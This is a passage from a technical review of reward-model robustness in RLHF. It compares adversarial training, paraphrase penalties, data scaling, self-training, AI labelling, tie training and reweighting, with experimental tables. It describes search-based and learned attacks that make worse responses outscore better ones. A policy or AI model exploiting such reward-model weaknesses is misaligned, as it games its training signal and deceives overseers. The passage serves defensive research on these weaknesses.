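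If a dangerous situation arises in one prompt in a million, a random sample of 57,900 comparisons has a 94% chance of missing it. A reward model may still handle the situation correctly if it generalizes well from other prompts. The shortage of examples comes partly from sampling at random. Nayebi recommends directing oversight at safety-critical cases instead of trying to cover everything uniformly. A few thousand comparisons chosen that way could contain more examples of the dangerous situation than a billion chosen at random.

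## What happens when reward models are trained to be robust

If premise 2 holds for reward models, training one to resist small changes to its input should lower its accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this tradeoff as a fundamental limit for language models. In most experiments on reward models, accuracy has changed by less than two points, sometimes upward, though one method lowered it by up to six. No method has come close to full robustness, so nobody knows how much accuracy a fully robust reward model would lose.

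### Adversarial training on edited text

Tamber and colleagues trained reward models against four kinds of change:

- simple edits, such as deleting a character or swapping two words
- swaps of word fragments, chosen with the help of the model's gradient
- unrelated sentences inserted into a response
- small shifts in the vectors that represent the text inside the model

For the first three kinds, they added a penalty to the usual comparison loss:

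$$L+w\,\max\big(0,\;r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

Here $y'$ is the altered version of a response $y$, and $w$ sets the strength of the training. The penalty is zero unless the alteration raises the score. For the vector shifts, the training adds the comparison loss on the shifted text, with a single search step for the worst shift. A combined method uses all four.

The main reward model started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters. It was trained on roughly 110,000 comparisons from the Skywork 80K collection and HelpSteer3, a set of human judgments.

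For the attack tests, Tamber and colleagues used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected responses. They kept only prompts whose responses every tested model ranked correctly. The attacker edited each rejected response until it outscored the chosen one or reached 512 steps, trying 256 variants per step. Training did not include one of the attacks, plausible word substitution, in which a separate language model proposes replacement words that fit the context.

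| | Ordinary training | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack success, simple edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Attack success, gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Attack success, plausible word substitutions | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence raises the score | 2.33% | 0.03% |
| Average benchmark accuracy | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Clean validation loss | 0.184 | 0.177 |

An adversary can pick whichever attack works best, so robust accuracy on these pairs is at most 0.7% before adversarial training and 3.0% after it. The attacks did become harder after training, with successful attacks using simple edits needing about 136 steps on average, up from 68.

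The 97.0% may overstate the remaining weakness, because replacing one plausible word with another could sometimes improve a bad answer, for example by correcting a wrong number. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some substitutions may deserve a higher score.

The 0.4-point fall in accuracy is too small to count as evidence of a tradeoff. Across all the settings tried for this model, average accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 64.3% and showed no consistent trend with the strength of training. The strongest training on simple edits cut the success rate of simple-edit attacks to 29.7%, raising the share of pairs that withstood these attacks from about 7% to 70%. Average accuracy with this training was 63.6%, slightly above the ordinary model's.

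The improvement in clean loss is less informative because of how Tamber and colleagues chose the training strengths. They set each method's medium strength at the value that minimized clean loss, then looked for weaker and stronger settings that still beat the ordinary model. This search will find robust models with good clean loss if any exist, but it can't show how quickly clean loss would worsen under much stronger training.

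#### Stronger training and the resulting policies

They came closer to that limit with an eight-billion-parameter reward model, reusing the settings tuned on the smaller one. High-strength combined training raised its clean loss from 0.157 to 0.158, while its average benchmark accuracy went from 66.9% to 67.1%. At medium strength, clean loss fell to 0.154 and accuracy rose to 67.8%.

They then trained policies against these reward models and had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compare the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. The table shows how the policies from adversarially trained reward models did against those from the ordinary one:

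| Training strength | Penalty for drift from the starting model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium | Weaker | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | Stronger | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | Weaker | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High | Stronger | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

Leaving out ties, the high-strength policies won 52% and 54% of the comparisons. These margins are modest but statistically significant, and the high-strength and medium-strength policies did about equally well against each other. The reward model's slightly worse fit to ordinary comparisons therefore didn't make it a worse training signal. The judge may share some biases with the reward models, which would make it rate the policies' answers higher or lower than people would.

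### How far protection carries over

Training against one kind of change often helps against related ones. Tamber and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the strength of each training method and the number of edits an attack needed. For reward models, training on simple edits had a correlation of 0.92 with resistance to simple edits, 0.86 with gradient-guided swaps and 0.67 with word substitutions. Training on inserted sentences also helped against all three, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.64.

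Shifting the internal vectors helped less, at 0.17 to 0.40, and at two of the three strengths it raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 2.3% to about 4%. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores did almost nothing for resistance to edits, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.14. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that repairs to a finished model can also carry over to kinds of alteration absent from their calibration data.

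How robust a model appears also depends on how extensively the attack searches. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a text retrieval model, which scores passages for a search engine. When the attack used a quarter as many steps and a quarter as many variants per step, adversarial training seemed to cut its success rate from 72% to 9%. Under the full search, the rate fell only from 99.7% to 78%. A developer who ran only the smaller search would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness, and even the full search may have missed some successful attacks.

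### Training on responses written to fool the model

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses an attacker that writes whole responses instead of editing existing ones. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that the target reward model scores above the average ordinary response but that a second reward model scores very low. It then pairs each successful attack with a good ordinary response to the same prompt and labels the ordinary response as preferred, so no person has to judge the pair.

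Against three leading reward models, the attacker found a higher-scoring response that human judges agreed was worse in 79% to 100% of cases. A standard synonym-replacement attack did so in only 13% to 20%. Word substitutions succeeded almost every time in Tamber and colleagues' later tests, but their search could try over 130,000 variants of each response, while the synonym attack tried at most 100. The synonym attack also counted as a success only if human judges agreed that the higher-scoring response was worse.

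Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs per round to roughly 7,000 human comparisons and retrained the reward model from scratch each time. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, falling 1.1 points on ordinary chat and rising 2.9 on difficult chat. This is weak evidence that robustness did not reduce accuracy, because they had used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to keep. Policies trained against the retrained model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual.

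Adv-RM's success against its own attack is a limited achievement, because the attacker is rewarded for finding responses on which two reward models disagree. A brittle feature that predicts human labels would tend to appear in both models, so exploiting it would earn the attacker little reward. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss bad responses that every reward model rates highly. Attacks on one large reward model also transferred weakly or not at all to others, which suggests that they mostly exploit quirks of individual models. If so, Adv-RM removes a different kind of brittleness from the one described in premise 1.

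Adding many more of the attacker's responses didn't help either. Beyond about 1,000 responses, the resulting policies got worse. Bukharin and colleagues say this was probably because the attacks were too similar to one another.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* generates responses that the reward model scores wrongly, building them word by word. To make a good response that scores badly, it takes a well-behaved language model's most likely next words and favors those that lower the reward. To make a bad response that scores well, it uses a badly behaved model and favors words that raise the reward. The researchers generated these responses for the 5% of training comparisons that the reward model fitted best, added them to the training data and retrained the reward model.

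They tested the result on 512 comparisons from each of two datasets, with extra wordiness, capital letters, repetition and misspellings added to the responses. The retrained models lost less accuracy on average from these changes, though slightly more from capitalization. On unaltered comparisons, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's human preference data, a loss of three comparisons, and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, a loss of nine. Both drops are consistent with premise 2, but chance could easily account for the smaller one and perhaps for the larger.

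Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They trained a process reward model, which checks a solution step by step, against a generator that turns correct steps into wrong ones. The labels came from reference solutions instead of human comparisons. They measured how many problems a solver got right with the model's guidance. On problems like those in the training data, the solver scored 0 to 1.8 points lower than with a model trained by the strongest rival method. On four other benchmarks, it scored higher in 15 of 16 cases. A model that gave up shortcuts specific to its training data would produce this pattern, although 1.8 points is only nine problems out of 500.

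### A clearer loss of accuracy

The best evidence for a tradeoff comes from Wu and colleagues. Their benchmark applies 28 fixed rewrites to comparisons from RewardBench. Some wrap the text in a template, some imitate typing errors or machine translation, and others target code, mathematics or safety. None is tailored to a particular model, and Wu and colleagues expect that tailored rewrites would do more damage. Even so, among seven leading reward models of the usual scoring type, the most accurate lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

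To improve robustness, they had a language model paraphrase each training response $y$ as $\tilde y$, then penalized any difference between the two scores:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The target $s$ is a human rating, because this model learned from ratings of individual responses. The data came from HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs of responses. As a control, they trained another model on the same paraphrases as ordinary extra data. Each cell below gives accuracy on the original comparisons, then on the rewritten ones:

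| Category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 93.0% / 80.8% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 67.5% / 54.6% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 79.8% / 72.6% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 85.2% / 67.0% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

With the penalty, accuracy on the original comparisons fell in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Accuracy on the rewritten comparisons rose by 3.2 to 4.3 points, except in safety, where it fell by 2.2. The model got worse on both measures in safety, so that category doesn't show a tradeoff. Wu and colleagues note that the training data had no explicit safety examples.

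They argue that the original accuracies are inflated, because a model can score well on RewardBench by exploiting artifacts such as the answer format in its mathematics items. That may be true of models whose developers tuned them to the benchmark, but it is less plausible here because the training data consisted of open-ended conversations. Ordinary training could have benefited from artifacts only if the same superficial features predicted the better response in both the training data and RewardBench. If they did, the features are brittle but informative, and according to premise 2, a model that gives them up loses accuracy.

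The paraphrases themselves could also have lowered accuracy. A paraphrase may drop a detail that made a response good or harmful, and the penalty then teaches the model to ignore that detail. The main experiments used $\alpha=10$, which gives consistency between paraphrases ten times the weight of the human ratings. This heavy weight can't fully explain the drop, though, because using the paraphrases as extra data also lowered accuracy in every category.

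Most of the gain was on types of rewrites not used in training. In difficult chat, for example, the drop in accuracy under paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the average drop under the other rewrites fell from 17.1 to 8.9. Tamber and colleagues found paraphrase training almost useless against a persistent search. Both results can hold because a model can handle typical rewordings better and still fail on the worst one a search can find.

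Another method improved robustness without lowering accuracy on the same benchmark. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model write versions of a response that were better or worse in one specific respect, such as factual accuracy, and also added ties. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%, and the model coped better with Wu and colleagues' rewrites. The losses in the table are therefore unlikely to reflect a limit set by the task. But the language model supplied information that the human comparisons lacked, so the result doesn't show that comparisons alone would have been enough.

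### The results side by side

| Study | Allowed changes | Training comparisons | Standard accuracy | Under the allowed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues | Searches of up to 512 steps | About 110,000 | 63.3% → 62.9% | At most 0.7% → 3.0% of correctly ranked pairs survive |
| Bukharin and colleagues | New responses from a trained attacker | About 7,000, plus 1,000 per round | 83.3% → 84.0% | Attack fails after two rounds |
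| Wu and colleagues, chat | 28 fixed rewrites | About 10,000 pairs of rated responses | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Anthropic data | Four fixed alterations | 42,537, plus 4,253 | 63.3% → 62.7% | Smaller average loss |
| *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, BeaverTails | Four fixed alterations | About 74,000, plus 7,400 | 68.8% → 67.0% | Smaller average loss |

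The last column mixes averages over fixed rewrites with results from searches, and only the searches come close to measuring robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues report averages, so a model can score 82.6% even if, for most comparisons, some rewrite would make it prefer the wrong response.

The adapted bound of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't predict a loss in the main experiment. Tamber and colleagues' ordinary model was 61.3% accurate on a benchmark of human preferences. If robust features alone can predict 75% of recorded labels, the bound on robust accuracy is $3\times38.7\%=116\%$, which places no limit on it. The tradeoff might appear only in much more accurate models or as robust accuracy gets much closer to standard accuracy.

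Existing models also show that standard accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge robot behavior from video and found that the general-purpose model with the lowest average error often changed its judgments when the instructions were paraphrased. The most stable general-purpose model was consistently inaccurate. Models built specifically to give rewards were much more stable than general-purpose ones, and size alone did not make a model stable.

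### More comparisons or better methods

Too few preference comparisons, weak training methods, or both could explain why reward models remain vulnerable after adversarial training. Existing results on larger datasets are mixed.

Tamber and colleagues ran their attacks on the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose developers used 26 million comparisons and, as far as is known, no adversarial training. The version with three billion parameters started from the same language model as theirs:

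| Reward model | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Word substitutions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3B, about 110,000 comparisons, ordinary training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 3B, about 110,000 comparisons, combined training | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| 3B, 26 million comparisons | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| 1B, 26 million comparisons | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| 8B, 26 million comparisons | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

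For the 3B model, training on over 200 times as much data gave about as much protection as combined adversarial training. This would support premise 3 if the amount of data were the only difference, but the Skywork comparisons also came from other sources, and AI models labeled most of them. The 8B model was trained on the same 26 million comparisons but was much easier to attack than the 3B model, so something other than quantity matters.

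In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on varying amounts of data, up to 15 million comparisons derived from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Their tests included responses with deliberate factual errors and polished answers that missed the question. At every model size, the loss on these tests fell as the data grew, roughly following a power law. The researchers suggest that models may miss such flaws for lack of training data.

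That is the best evidence so far that more comparisons would help, but it concerns standard error on difficult comparisons. Nobody searched for a rewording that would fool the models. More data also brought no clear improvement on tests of subjective preference.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment with simulated robots, which used 200 to 2,000 comparisons for training and tested on a task outside the training distribution. With more comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry training improved only slightly and soon leveled off. A method that also used a stated reason for each preference kept improving and reached 91.3% accuracy. The experiment shows that ordinary training can stop benefiting from more comparisons early, but not whether the second method did better because of its design or because the reasons gave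 it more information.

#### An experiment that could tell them apart

The missing measurement is robust accuracy as a function of the number of comparisons, at a fixed model size. The corresponding curve for standard accuracy has existed since 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives this fit for comparisons about helpfulness:

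$$\text{accuracy}\approx0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point.

For the robust version, a researcher would draw random subsets of different sizes from one dataset, train the same language model on each subset both ordinarily and adversarially, and run the same strong attacks on every result. The possible outcomes have different explanations:

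| As comparisons increase | Most likely obstacle |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy rises toward standard accuracy under both kinds of training | Too few comparisons |
| Robust accuracy rises only under adversarial training | The ordinary training objective |
| Robust accuracy levels off far below standard accuracy under both | Weak methods, biased labels or a limit set by the task |

The difference in standard accuracy between standard and robust training also matters. If it disappears as the dataset grows, the tradeoff came from the limited sample. If it persists, the tradeoff came from the training method or the data distribution, and trying a better method on the same data would help to separate these two causes. Two dataset sizes would not be enough, because Chen and colleagues showed that the difference can grow before it shrinks.

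An experiment on data size would require some changes to Tamber and colleagues' design. They tested only prompts that every model ranked correctly, which is reasonable for comparing attacks. But when data size varies, the weakest model would determine which prompts remained, and those would probably be the easiest. Comparisons that a model gets wrong before any attack should therefore count as failures. The attacks should also both lower the chosen response's score and raise the rejected one's.

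Label noise needs its own control, because standard accuracy can hide its effects. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that randomly swapping 10% of the labels in Anthropic's human preference data lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to half, the correlation between a response's length and its score grew from 0.16 to 0.39. With half the labels swapped at random, the labels contain no information about preferences, so the model's reliance on length presumably came from the underlying language model or the training process. Repeating the data-size experiment at two noise levels would show whether noisy labels only slow the rise in robust accuracy or also lower the level it reaches.

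The experiment would take a moderate amount of compute. Tamber and colleagues used about 36 GPU-hours for combined training of a 3B model, and their most compute-intensive attack took about 24 more per model. Four dataset sizes, two kinds of training and three repetitions make 24 models. Even if every model took as much compute to train as the largest, and each of the three editing attacks took as much as the most compute-intensive one, the total would be about 2,600 GPU-hours, or twice that with a second noise level.

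## Information that does not come from human comparisons

Premise 4 is that only more comparisons can make up for a shortage of them. The first evidence against it came from work on image classification, in the same Gaussian task that supports premise 3.

### Labels that a classifier gives itself

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently studied a procedure called self-training. In the Gaussian task it has three steps:

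1. Apply the averaging learner to the labeled examples, which gives a first classifier.
2. Use the first classifier to guess labels for a large set of unlabeled inputs. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Apply the averaging learner to the unlabeled inputs and their pseudo-labels, which gives the final classifier.

This works because the first classifier becomes accurate on ordinary inputs long before it becomes robust. In the million-feature case, one labeled example gives 99.4% standard accuracy and no robust accuracy. Nearly all of its pseudo-labels are therefore correct. By the same formulas as before, 100 pseudo-labeled inputs give a robust accuracy of about 98%, compared with 99.2% for 100 true labels.

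Uesato and colleagues prove that one labeled example and a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabeled inputs are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. Carmon and colleagues study a noisier version, in which averaging needs $n_0$ labeled examples to bring the standard error down to one third. For a robust error of at most 0.1%, their theorems require:

| | Labeled examples | Unlabeled inputs |
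|---|---:|---:|
| Labels only | $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}$ | 0 |
| Self-training | $n_0$ | $288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}$ |

With $n_0=100$, $d=10^8$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the first method uses 25,000 labeled examples, and the second uses 100 labeled examples plus 1.8 million unlabeled inputs. The second method uses 72 times as many unlabeled inputs as the first uses labeled examples, mostly to allow for wrong pseudo-labels. The proof assumes that up to a fraction $q=5/12$ of the pseudo-labels are wrong, which makes the noise multiplier $1/(1-2q)^2$ equal to 36. A rough step elsewhere in the proof doubles this to 72.

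The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues still applies to the total number of inputs, labeled and unlabeled, because a learner given every label could ignore some of the labels. Self-training changes how many of those inputs need a label.

The results on photographs were similar. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier on 73,000 labeled pictures of house numbers and measured 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding 531,000 pictures with their labels removed raised it to 86.0%, and restoring those labels raised it only to 86.4%. On CIFAR-10, training with 500,000 additional unlabeled images gave 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method that used only the labeled images. Standard accuracy was also higher.

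In these experiments, the second round of training was adversarial. When Carmon and colleagues used ordinary training on the same pseudo-labeled CIFAR-10 images, standard accuracy reached 96.4% but robust accuracy was zero. The extra inputs therefore improved robustness only when the training objective included it.

The unlabeled inputs also have to resemble the labeled ones. Carmon and colleagues' analysis implies that if only half of them are relevant to the task, about four times as many are needed in total. Uesato and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall from 53.4% to 49.0% when they increased the number of unlabeled images from 200,000 to 500,000, which they attribute to the less relevant images in the larger set. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves for Gaussian models that unlabeled data from a similar source improve robustness and that data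 from a very different source reduce it.

### Where the analogy with responses fails

A language model can write millions of unlabeled responses at almost no cost. A developer could fit a first reward model to human comparisons, use it to rank pairs of the generated responses, and train a second reward model adversarially on those rankings.

Whether this helps depends on the kind of error. Uesato and colleagues use a simple bound:

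$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\text{standard error}+P\big[\exists\,x'\in B(x):\;f(x')\ne f(x)\big].$$

The last term is the chance that an allowed change alters the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right, so training on unlabeled data can reduce it. For a reward model, it is the chance that an allowed rewording changes a ranking. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty targets this kind of instability. The penalty itself doesn't require human labels, but it does require a person or model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning.

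Unlabeled data can't reduce the other term in the same way, because the first reward model's mistakes follow from the features it relies on and its pseudo-labels repeat them. If both reward models are linear and the new pairs cover every direction, only the first model's ranking rule fits all the pseudo-labels. A second model that fits them will therefore reward length if the first one does.

Uesato and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 by generating pseudo-labels with classifiers whose error rates ranged from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy hardly changed until about 23% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Under ordinary training, though, each additional point of pseudo-label error lowered standard accuracy by about 0.78 points. They describe the classifier that unlimited pseudo-labeled data would produce as "a smoothed version of the base classifier". A reward model can be very smooth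 and still consistently prefer the longer answer.

The Gaussian task is also unusually favorable to learning from unlabeled data. Its inputs vary most along the line between the two class means, which is also the direction that separates the labels. A learner could find that direction without any labels and then use one label to decide which end is positive. Human preferences have no such fixed relation to how responses vary. Pairs of responses might well differ most in length, for example. If the true reward weights could point in any direction, the distribution of unlabeled pairs would not depend on them, so the pairs would give no information about the weights.

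### Representations from pretraining

Reward models start with information about which directions matter, because developers build them from pretrained language models. The Gaussian task shows how much this could help. Suppose the learner in the million-feature case knows that the true means lie within a particular set of 10,000 directions, each spread over many features. It can discard the part of its estimate that lies outside those directions, which removes 99% of the estimation error. A single labeled example then gives a robust accuracy of about 99%, which required 100 examples without this knowledge.

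Carmon and colleagues compare two published image classifiers that illustrate the benefit of adversarial pretraining. One was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 alone and had a robust accuracy of 45.8%. The other was first adversarially trained on ImageNet and reached 57.4%, or at most 52.9% under a longer attack, with nearly the same standard accuracy. But ImageNet has its own labels, and language models don't normally get adversarial pretraining.

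For reward models, some of the best evidence comes from Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In its Easy comparisons, the correct response has the richer style. In the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the incorrect response has the richer style. They trained reward models on the same Skywork comparisons, starting from three sizes of the language model Gemma 2:

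| Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 billion | 85.8% | 67.2% | 41.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| 27 billion | 87.7% | 71.2% | 44.3% | 79.4% |

The largest model gained almost eight points on RewardBench 2 but fewer than three on the Hard comparisons, where it still did worse than guessing. A better language model presumably represents correctness better, but it also represents length and formatting, and pretraining does not mark those as irrelevant to quality.

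Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that a reward model can inherit irrelevant signals from the language model it is built on. Their method splits the model's internal representation into two parts. Only the first part can influence the score, and training limits how much information that part can hold. Training also strips the second part of anything that predicts preferences. They report that the resulting models were less sensitive to length and flattery.

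This method does not require anyone to name the spurious features, and it can discard redundant ones. However, it cannot recognize a biased label, because the preference labels are its only evidence about quality. If length helps predict those labels even after the model accounts for quality, the training objective favors keeping length in the part that sets the score.

Pretraining knowledge comes from ordinary text, whose writers weren't trying to teach anyone how to grade chatbot answers. It helps to the extent that the features that matter for predicting text also matter for judging it.

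### Labels and filters from AI models

Another language model can label comparisons or check human labels. Skywork-Reward-V2 is the largest public example. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers selected 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million, and the resulting reward models resisted length and formatting biases better than any previous model on RM-Bench. At Lambert's prices, 26 million human labels would cost at least $26 million, and the same number of AI labels would cost less than $260,000.

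Filtering can be worthwhile even though it discards data. Suppose human labels are correct 80% of the time, an AI model's labels are correct 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Keeping only the comparisons on which they agree removes 29% of the data and raises the share of correct labels to 96%. By the noise formula, an averaging learner gets about 65% more value from the remaining comparisons than from the full set of human labels.

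The gain depends on how independent the errors of people and the AI model are. If both favor confident wording, they will agree on the comparisons where it misleads them, and the filter will keep those comparisons. Wang and colleagues cite Fein and others, who found lasting biases involving length, flattery and expressions of uncertainty in five reward models, including some from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Tamber and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against these models more than half the time.

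Here the AI model has to pick the better response more often than not, preferably for different reasons than the annotators. Its developers train it to do this, partly on human preference data.

### Pairs that break a correlation

Basic tie training, described earlier, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. The difficulty is to obtain such pairs.

RRM, a method from 2025, does so without identifying any spurious feature. For a given prompt, it takes two responses that were written for other prompts and labels them a tie. Neither answers the question, so any preference between them must come from something other than how well they fit the prompt. But one may be better reasoned or better written, and the tie then teaches the reward model to ignore that too. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that this is why their theory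 of ties doesn't cover RRM's pairs.

Ties can also already be present in the data. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a language model on new facts, using reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. An AI judge found that about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the labels on these pairs and weighted them so that the style signals cancelled. For example, with two pairs that differ in facts and three that differ only in style, each reversed pair gets a weight of ⅔, because $2-3\times\tfrac23=0$. The reweighted training improved accuracy, while ordinary preference training on the same reference answers did not. The cancellation assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair.

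#### Choosing which ties to use

*Selective Tie Learning* addresses the cost of training on many ties. A model that already scores two tied responses equally learns nothing from them. If it scores one of them $m$ points higher, the push toward equality is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. A large gap also suggests that the pair differs in the features the model relies on most. Assuming that the spurious differences are normally distributed with a suitable covariance, Moya and colleagues prove that the expected reduction in reliance is proportional to

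$$m\tanh\!\left(\frac m2\right).$$

A tie with a gap of 2 should therefore help about twelve times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. The rule is to score all candidate ties with the existing model and keep those with the largest gaps.

They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks. One was a version of the earlier hotel task, in which seven irrelevant details usually tracked quality. In the other, safe responses usually contained more copies of a blue diamond emoji than unsafe ones. They made ties by copying the better response and then replacing the seven details or deleting the emojis. Accuracy on pairs where the correlation was reversed was:

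| Ties added to 5,000 comparisons | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without ties, accuracy on the reversed hotel pairs was 30.5%. On ordinary hotel pairs, it was about 98% with or without ties. On ordinary emoji pairs, using all the ties lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6%, which is a tradeoff of the kind in premise 2. The safe response had more diamonds in about 97.5% of ordinary pairs, so a model that stopped using the diamond count lost a nearly perfect way to identify the safe response.

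These results come from models trained afresh on the comparisons and ties together. When Moya and colleagues instead continued training the biased hotel model with all the ties, accuracy on reversed pairs rose to 80.2%. But the mean squared gap between equally good hotels rose from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas fresh training gave 0.48. Higher accuracy on reversed pairs therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the spurious feature.

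In both tasks, the researchers planted the spurious features and knew how to change them without affecting quality. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build useful ties when nobody knows which feature is spurious.

### New weights for old comparisons

Wang and colleagues added no training pairs at all. They changed how much each existing comparison counted, using a quantity called its susceptibility, which estimates how giving it more weight would affect the loss on some other set of comparisons. For training comparison $j$ and benchmark split $i$, it is

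$$\chi_{ij}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_i(w),\;\ell_j(w)-L(w)\big].$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the average loss on the split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the comparison and $L$ is the average training loss. The covariance is over many parameter settings $w$ close to the trained model's. If the nearby settings that fit comparison $j$ unusually well also do well on the Hard split, giving $j$ more weight should lower the Hard loss.

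They then solved for the smallest change in the comparisons' weights that would, to a first approximation, lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for these they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Retraining the nine-billion-parameter model on the 74,508 reweighted comparisons raised Hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6%. Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, average accuracy over the whole benchmark hardly changed, and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

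The method did more than penalize length. The weights correlated only weakly with the difference in word count (−0.23), and reweighting by length alone gave much worse results. One bad side effect was that Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless prompts, which a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training comparisons in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Resetting the weights of those comparisons to normal recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain on Hard comparisons.

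The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the two-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 in the largest Gemma model, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model. Reusing the weights avoids recomputing the susceptibilities, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

Since the training comparisons stayed the same, their number can't fully explain the original model's poor Hard accuracy. They contained enough information for a noticeably better result once the researchers knew which ones to emphasize. That knowledge came from RM-Bench, whose creators had rewritten responses in several styles and knew which were correct. The researchers also measured the improvement on RM-Bench, so a new set of style-controlled comparisons might show a smaller gain.

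### Reasons attached to preferences

A comparison records which option someone preferred, and a written reason can record why. ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, uses a language model to turn the reason into a vector $\psi$. It then divides its internal description $\phi$ of a robot's behavior into a part along that vector and a remainder:

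$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

Each part contributes to the score. Training requires the part along the reason to predict the preference, and the stricter version of the method also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both options' scores. A feature unrelated to the stated reason can then explain little of the choice.

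In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the task of picking one up and always blue in the task of placing one in a bin. The test swapped the colors. Accuracy after the swap, by number of training comparisons per task, was:

| Task and method | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Picking up, no reasons | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
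| Picking up, reasons as an extra training target | 54.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| Picking up, ReCouPLe | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Placing, no reasons | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Placing, reasons as an extra training target | 73.3% | 72.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
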